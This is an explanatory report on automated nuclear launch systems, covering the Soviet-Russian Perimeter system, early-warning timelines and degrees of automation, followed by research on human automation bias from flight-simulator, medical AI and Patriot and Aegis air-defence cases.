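# Automated Nuclear Launch Systems: Automation Bias, Technical Malfunction and Hacking

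## How a nuclear launch decision works and which parts can be automated

An automated nuclear launch system is one that, once its operators switch it on, can launch nuclear weapons or release the authority to launch them without a new decision by national leaders. The best-known example is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s and which Russia says it keeps on duty. Such a system could cause an unintended launch if people trust it too much, if it malfunctions, or if an intruder deceives it or sends it commands. How much damage each fault could do depends on where the system is used in the process from first warning to launch.

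Nuclear command and control (often abbreviated to NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The American network alone contains more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. No public evidence shows that any state has handed the launch decision itself to a machine, but computers have done much of the work before and after that decision for decades.

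### From sensor to launch

The decision chain begins with the early-warning system, the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to command centres. Podvig (2002), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that the system's primary mission is to detect an attack before the missiles reach their targets. Podvig (1994) explains that this warning allows a state to get its bombers into the air and fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Strategists call it launch on warning when a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed.

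Satellites normally detect an attack first, because their infrared sensors pick up the hot exhaust of a missile as it climbs. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon, and measure its path. Computers combine the data, estimate how many missiles are flying and where they will land, and pass a warning to a command centre. Officers there judge whether the sensors are working properly and whether an attack is politically plausible. If they cannot dismiss the warning, they alert the national leadership, which decides whether to retaliate. If the leaders decide to retaliate, missile, submarine and bomber crews receive a coded order, check the code and carry out the order.

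In the United States the president alone can authorise nuclear use. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes Kazbek, a computerised network that connects Russia's leadership to its forces. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal called Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase". A terminal sends a permission code to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. The permission takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two terminals.

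In a 1992 interview, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, gave unusually exact timings for the Soviet version of this chain. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. His figures concern land-based missiles arriving from the United States. The timeline below combines them and allows ten minutes for the leaders to decide.

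| Time before first impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | Satellites detect the launch |
| About 14 minutes | Radar confirms that the missiles are heading for Soviet territory |
| About 4 minutes | Leaders decide |
| 13 seconds later | The order reaches every launch site |
| Up to 60 seconds after that | Missiles are ready to fire |

That leaves a little under three minutes to spare. Korobushin considered this ample, and he took the short times as proof that the whole system existed to fire while American missiles were still in the air. Ryabikhin, however, says satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radar does. If Korobushin is right, that cannot be true for a missile crossing from North America, though it may be true for shorter flights. It is also unclear how much of the Russian force could react so fast today. RECNA's *Russian nuclear weapons capability*, from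 a research centre at Nagasaki University, says about 160 Russian missiles can launch within 15 minutes, but it also gives an estimate that 96 per cent of deployed land-based missiles are on high alert. Those numbers come from analyses from 2017 and 2014.

Submarines leave less time for every step because they can fire from much closer. In 1995 Russian officers briefly feared that a research rocket launched from Norway was a missile from an American submarine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Kazbek set off an alert on all three briefcases, and President Boris Yeltsin and his advisers followed the rocket on their terminals during an emergency teleconference. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline, so detection, assessment and decision together had to fit into about ten minutes. In a commonly quoted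 worst case, accurate missiles fired from just off the coast would leave less than three minutes of warning. That is too little time for the ten minutes in Korobushin's timetable, and a leader would have to either act on the first report or accept that the order might never go out.

### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

In the Soviet timetable, satellites reported an attack half an hour before impact, but commanders deliberately waited some 16 minutes for radar to track the missiles before considering the attack confirmed. An infrared satellite detects heat and light, so sunlight reflecting off clouds can trigger a false alarm. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echo, which reflected sunlight does not produce. Solar activity can also interfere with radar, but that interference does not make a satellite detect a rocket plume. When both systems report the same missiles on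 the same path, a single natural cause is unlikely to explain both reports.

The check works only to the extent that the two sensors are independent. If both feed the same faulty computer, or the same intruder has reached both, the second report adds no information. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack defeats several safeguards that their designers assumed were independent. Agreement between sensors also does not establish that a launch is a nuclear attack. Ryabikhin points out that a real launch may be an accident, part of an exercise or a non-nuclear attack, and that the computer may have the trajectory wrong.

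Waiting for the second sensor takes about half of the available time if the missile is land-based, and may take all of it if the missile is fired from a nearby submarine. This gives planners a standing reason to act on one sensor or to speed up the steps that follow.

### Degrees of automation

Speeding up those steps usually means giving more of them to machines, and the degree of human control is commonly described with three terms. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can only veto it. When people are out of the loop, nobody has any part in the action once the system is on. A state can choose differently for each step, so a country whose president personally decides on nuclear use may still leave the warning before that decision almost entirely to computers.

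Russian early warning comes close to that arrangement. According to Ryabikhin, its designers wanted to automate warning messages as much as possible. They first planned a visual channel so that operators could evaluate satellite data themselves, but later removed it. The software assigns the threat level and sends the warning. The operator reports through a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that commanders should block it as an error. The chief designers defended this by saying that leading experts write the algorithm and test it repeatedly, whereas an operator has less training and may be in any emotional state. That argument is reasonable for situations the experts have foreseen, but Ryabikhin concedes that no algorithm can fully anticipate natural events, unfamiliar foreign missiles or deliberate provocation, among other things.

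A decision-support system assesses a situation or recommends an action, but it does not act or issue warnings itself, and it leaves the decision to a person. The KGB had one in the 1980s, a computer program called VRYAN that tracked the balance of strength between the superpowers and was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. The leaders formally remained "in the loop", but that does not establish how much of the judgement was still theirs.

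Most automation in nuclear forces follows if-then rules written by programmers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) compares it to an airliner's autopilot, which is dependable in predictable conditions but often poor in new ones because it can only follow its rules. Machine learning systems instead find patterns in many examples, without programmers specifying those patterns. They can therefore handle messier data, such as satellite images, but their users may be unable to explain why they reached a particular result.

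Machine learning for nuclear warning is also limited by a shortage of examples. Test launches provide plenty of data on what a missile looks like, but there are no data on what preparations for a surprise nuclear attack look like, because no such attack has ever happened. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a learning system could at best flag an opponent's behaviour as unusual. Fixed rules have the same problem, because the analysts who write them do not know the reliable signs of an attack either.

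### Always and never

Every nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it, even during an attack, and never fire otherwise. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the political scientist Scott Sagan called this the always/never dilemma and judged it effectively impossible to meet both requirements.

A simple calculation shows why the two pull against each other. Suppose that a launch needs a confirmation, and that the person or device giving it makes two kinds of mistake, each one time in a hundred: confirming a launch that nobody ordered, and failing to confirm a real order. Now require two independent confirmations. Wrongful launches fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, while failures to carry out a real order rise from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100. In peacetime that is an excellent bargain. In a war that has destroyed half the communication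 links, each confirmation fails to arrive half the time, and the same rule blocks three genuine orders out of four. A planner who fears that outcome can drop one confirmation, or let a machine supply it when no human answers. Either change helps retaliation and gives back some or all of the protection against a launch by mistake. (The numbers are illustrative; nobody has published real ones.)

Russia compromises by requiring permission from two of its three briefcase terminals, so the loss of one leader does not prevent a launch and no leader can give permission alone.

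Automation has mostly served the "always" side. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but computers on both sides could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. Russian missiles are said to return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan. This ensures that a hurried launch order will work, but it also means that a Russian missile fired by accident would fly towards the United States instead of into the sea.

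Horowitz and colleagues list forms of automation that could help with both demands, such as software that carries an order through jamming without corrupting it, or that processes sensor data faster and gives leaders longer to think. Automation strains the second demand when it removes a point at which somebody could have stopped the process. States also weigh the two errors differently. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry first about a false warning, a report of an attack that is not happening, while Chinese officials worry first about missing a real attack.

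### Perimeter

Perimeter is the furthest any state is known to have gone for the sake of "always". David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, traces it to the late 1970s in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). Soviet leaders had begun to fear "decapitation", a strike that kills the leadership before it can order retaliation. NATO was then preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official who joined the Korobushin interview, said that because these missiles could not reach most Soviet launch sites, their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

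Perimeter is normally off, and the leadership or the high command decides whether to activate it in a crisis. When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on. Former Soviet officers have said the purpose of this arrangement was to let a leader facing an ambiguous warning switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leadership died.

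Once active, the system watches for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Korobushin listed the signs as light, radioactivity and a sudden rise in air pressure, and other officials added ground shaking. Using a combination of signals guards against a false trigger from any one of them, much as satellite and radar data are checked against each other.

If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system tests whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. Accounts differ on whether it then moves towards a launch if the links work but the General Staff stays silent. Horowitz and colleagues say the system waits between about 15 minutes and an hour, then passes on launch authority unless an order to halt has arrived. Valery Yarynich, one of the developers, described the waiting period as a safeguard. In his account, if the links worked and no further signs of attack came during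 that time, the system shut down on the assumption that someone in charge had survived. It transferred authority only if the links had failed.

Authority then passes to duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Hoffman describes three officers with a checklist of three conditions: the leadership has given permission in advance by activating the system, contact with the leadership has been lost, and sensors have detected nuclear explosions. If all three hold, the officers launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over Soviet territory and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. Ryabikhin writes that these missiles can fire even if the personnel at the missile units are dead. The officers in the bunker may therefore be the last people able to stop the launch.

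The rockets are the best-documented part. Soviet engineers tested them in flight between 1979 and 1986, and the system entered service in 1985 or 1986, depending on the source. It is much less certain whether the system could ever work without the officers in the bunker. Korobushin told his interviewer that it would launch all remaining missiles automatically, without anyone pushing a button. In 1993 Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and a leading expert on nuclear command, also described sensors that would activate the rockets without human action. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair later called the system semi-automatic.

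Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, gave a conflicting account. He told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that his superiors had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and nobody built it. Korobushin was the same general who had described the automatic system to the interviewer some months before. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, also said that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous. Hoffman also describes a fully automatic design that planners drew up and abandoned.

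These testimonies are limited as evidence. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports that retired officials gave them years after the events to a Pentagon contractor, whose study remained unpublished until 2009. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are based on notes, not recordings. Most of the testimonies can be reconciled if the Soviet Union built the sensors, the bunker and the rockets but left out the device that would have let the sensors trigger the rockets without a human. This interpretation is probably right, though no Russian document has confirmed it.

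Anthony Barrett's 2016 analysis for RAND, an American research institute, describes Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as a system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. It therefore counts as an automated nuclear launch system whether or not there are officers in the bunker. The open question is whether anyone remains in the loop once the leaders are no longer involved.

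Public information about Perimeter's present condition is fragmentary. In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that the system existed and was on combat duty. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reproduces a news agency headline from November 2018 announcing that it had been modernised. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be ...". Podvig's blog, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, noted a reported test of a command missile called Sirena-M in June 2022 and the deployment of new command missiles at Yur'ya that August. Russia is evidently renewing the command missiles, but these reports do not show how the sensors and the bunker work now. Ryabikhin treats the claim that artificial intelligence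 (AI) runs the central component as unconfirmed. Some American analysts have proposed that the United States build an equivalent system.

### What is automated today

Outside Perimeter, automation is most extensive in warning and in the delivery of orders. The United States already uses rule-based software to combine warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists workshop. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking a possible launch and human operators interpreting what they see. Both superpowers automated the delivery of orders during the Cold War. The American network that came into service in 1968 needed a person to start a transmission, but could then finish sending it even if an attack destroyed the command centres. Russia has since planned equipment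 that sends combat orders directly to the missile launchers. The launch decision remains with people, and the Pentagon repeated in February 2026 that this was its policy.

Newer forms of AI are entering nuclear operations slowly, and mostly in peripheral roles. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which concentrates on intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The one use they name within nuclear command and control is defending its networks against cyberattack. The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on a tool that is part of the same trend, but this is evidence about military planning in general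 and does not establish any nuclear use.

The new software comes closest to the launch decision in warning analysis. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a more ambitious system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the planned "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", which would combine satellite images, radar data, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and give each alert a score for the software's confidence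 in it.

This was a request for proposals, with a deadline of 24 September, not a working system. Its stated purpose is missile and space defence, not nuclear retaliation, but it is still relevant to the launch chain because the software would use the kinds of data that nuclear early warning uses. Its alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human step at all. The software would also send results directly to other machines to drive automated command and control. The same product could therefore advise people or automatically trigger further action, depending on how a military unit sets it up.

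Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop reported that much of the American nuclear network is too old to run modern AI. They saw little danger in using AI for maintenance, but more in using it for war planning, targeting and advice to leaders, where reliable data are scarce and human checks are hard to include. They also doubted one of the main arguments for the technology, that faster analysis gives leaders more time, since it may simply lead everyone to expect a faster decision.

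## Why people over-trust automated systems

A person in the loop protects against a machine's mistakes only by noticing them in time. Automation bias makes that less likely. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine, and have found it in both students and experienced professionals.

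### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it. For example, an early-warning officer might pass on a false satellite warning even though the radars show nothing. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer might overlook a failed radar because no fault light came on.

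*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes civilian examples of both. Britain's Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, based on faulty accounting software. Those who relied on the software found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the computer was wrong. In the United States, a Tesla driver died in 2016 when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel, and did not take over.

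Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely than the task requires. A driver who reads emails while Autopilot steers is complacent even if nothing goes wrong, whereas automation bias shows up in a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that both result from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against using "complacency" as a catch-all explanation for errors, because it suggests laziness. They argue that many of these errors come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, and depend on the particular case, the operator's skill and the computer's design.

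People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even though the machine has the better record. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those physicians scored 76 per cent on written cases, against 74 per cent for physicians without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Some physicians may have dismissed the model's correct answers or asked it poor questions.

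Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a person can be free of automation bias without being averse to algorithms. The useful skill is to accept the machine's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is harder than trusting or distrusting machines in general.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the founding experiments in the 1990s, using NASA software that simulates flying an airliner. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched gauges for dangerous readings. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do.

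The researchers designed the aid to handle 88 of 100 events correctly, fail to announce six and give a wrong instruction for the other six. They had told the students that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
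| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 40 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events, so the events were not hard to see. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

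The aid still improved the overall score, because each student gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. That trade-off is worthwhile if every mistake is equally serious, but not in a task where a single wrong instruction can do more harm than all the correct ones do good.

Skitka also asked whether this behaviour is really a bias, since a busy person who follows a usually reliable aid may be making sensible use of limited attention. Two of the results count against that explanation. The students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it, so any attention they saved by not checking did not noticeably improve their other work. They also guessed, on average, that only about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they obeyed most of the wrong ones. Their over-reliance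 in this experiment therefore did not depend on overestimating the aid.

### How reliance builds up

People usually start to rely on an automated system after a run of correct outputs. Each time a check confirms that the system was right, checking seems more like wasted effort, and users do it less often. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in the weeks before the fatal crash of 2016 and wrote that he "got so comfortable" with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

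Checking an automated system's output also takes time and sometimes expertise. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI system more often when its output is harder to verify independently. This is a problem because organisations tend to buy such systems for tasks that people find slow or difficult.

Operators then turn their attention to other work, and even if they glance back at the instruments, they may not take in what they show. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this "looking but not seeing". Participants in studies of prescribing software opened the information that would have exposed the computer's mistake and still made the error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, then asked them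 to explain their decisions. The pilots tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. So if an investigator asks an operator whether the other instruments agreed with an alarm, the operator may sincerely give a wrong answer.

Finally, people start to feel that they share responsibility with the system. After Skitka's simulated flights, students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for following wrong instructions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The 39 respondents answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

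### Why a more reliable machine gets less scrutiny

If people check a machine less after a run of correct outputs, they will check a more accurate machine even less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by the medical informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* argues that improving hospital software reduces the total number of errors but makes clinicians less able to detect those that remain.

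Users check a machine less closely when it is rarely wrong, and a safety estimate that ignores this will undercount errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mediocre machine gives 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 and its wary users catch 60 per cent of them, so 20 errors get through. Engineers then build a machine that is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs. If users still caught 60 per cent of errors, 0.4 would get through per 1,000 outputs. But they have stopped looking closely and catch only 10 per cent, so 0.9 get through. The new machine is still far safer than the old one, but it lets through more than twice as many errors as its designers calculated, because they assumed that users would catch the same share of errors however reliable the machine was.

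The gap matters most where errors are extremely rare and extremely harmful. An operator may then work an entire career without seeing the machine fail, and so never learn what a failure looks like.

### Doctors working with AI

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors realistic cases with known answers and plant errors in the computer's advice. In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and human-computer interaction. They pooled comparable medical studies and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong after receiving bad advice.

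Other experiments have produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made twelve of the next 40 wrong.

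| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This gap reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A comparison with unaided work separates the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the level reached without advice.

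Chatbots have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

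Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70 per cent of these physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but that does little to weaken the result, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and measured how the physicians responded. It is less clear whether people over-trust chatbots more than older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

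### What raises and lowers the effect

Expertise reduces over-trust but does not eliminate it. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly. The expertise also has to be in the task itself, because someone who knows the software well but cannot read a mammogram has nothing to compare its output with.

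Parasuraman and Manzey found that a high workload makes complacency more likely. The evidence on time pressure and stress is less consistent, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita list both among the conditions that can either worsen or reduce automation bias. A short deadline leaves less time for checking, which should increase reliance on the system, but a person under extreme stress may reject a correct output.

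Display layout also matters, including the order in which information appears. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Both laypeople and physicians did this, and the effect on physicians was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. An explanation can help an expert find a flaw in the machine's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Studies have not found that explanations consistently reduce automation bias.

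Specific warnings about individual outputs look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy score and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning than the other group, though the uncertainty range was 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings averaged the judgements of three different language models, so a mistake they shared with the chatbot could still get a green light.

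The evidence that accountability reduces over-trust in automation is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may protect people from over-trust, even if telling them they are accountable does not create that feeling. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so it may also be that careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

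### Do training and a second person remove it?

Organisations commonly respond to automation bias by training people to expect it or by adding a second person. Skitka's group tested both with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two types of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

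The order to check and the "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect. Teaching students about the bias reduced errors of commission. Those students followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 under the ordinary training. The teaching had no effect on errors of omission, perhaps because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to question.

Training in using current AI has not solved the problem either. All the physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the course may have prevented some errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked through cases with a chatbot, but they could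 not reliably tell when it was helping them and when it was misleading them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Skitka's results show that some training reduces it, though, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found American military cadets less prone to it than comparable civilians.

Adding a second person was even less effective. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone, on either type of error. Participants overall followed about 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had that chance of being fooled, and either could stop the error independently, pairs would have followed only about 29 per cent. The two members were not independent, because both relied on the same aid on the same screen. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring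 the flight. A second person with separate instruments and no other job might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

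## Over-trust among missile crews and crisis decision-makers

Air-defence crews do a job much like that of a nuclear early-warning officer. They watch tracks on a screen, decide within minutes or seconds whether they are under attack, and rely on a machine that is usually right. In some of their accidents the crew trusted the machine too much, and in one the crew misread its correct output.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

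The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how its software classifies each tracked object as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and answer to a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a person must order each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the crew stops it.

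On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

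The missing IFF reply was much weaker evidence against the Tornado than it seemed, because a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF equipment sends no reply, just like an enemy missile. Even so, it must have looked like a second piece of evidence that the Tornado was hostile.

In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a crew member approved a launch against a wrongly identified track. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace these approvals to how the Army had taught crews to use the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Training favoured rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged confidence in the system. Crews got into the habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

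The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and found a chain of human and technical failures. It criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating rules as badly suited to the mission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that when procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not the operator's psychology. Teaching a Patriot crew about automation bias would have done little good if standing instructions still required the crew to fight in automatic mode.

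### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy's Aegis system has comparable automatic modes, but sailors have a larger part in using them. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not answer. It also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy, so a crew that doubted its equipment could still end up shooting.

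Human judgement had failed on an Aegis ship three years before that manual appeared. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, but later analysis found that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

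In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) gives the opposite account, that Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much. The American military investigation, which had the ship's recorded data, supports the first account, in which Aegis's output was correct. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore treat the case as algorithm aversion, but that assumes the crew understood the output. Kania partly blames a complicated display, and people expecting an attack may misread a screen without deciding to overrule it.

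Distrusting the computer is a poor defence against a false alarm if the crew is already convinced that an attack is coming. An early-warning officer in a crisis would need to doubt that belief too.

### Measuring reliance on military advice

These accidents do not show how common over-trust is. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In China and Russia, only city dwellers took part.

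In the experiment Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe, participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

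Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Over-trust appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the most background. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

However, "background" mostly meant exposure to AI. Having heard or read about AI counted for 40 per cent of the score, and experience such as programming or using AI applications counted for another 40 per cent. Factual knowledge counted for only 20 per cent, because 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who understand how AI systems fail.

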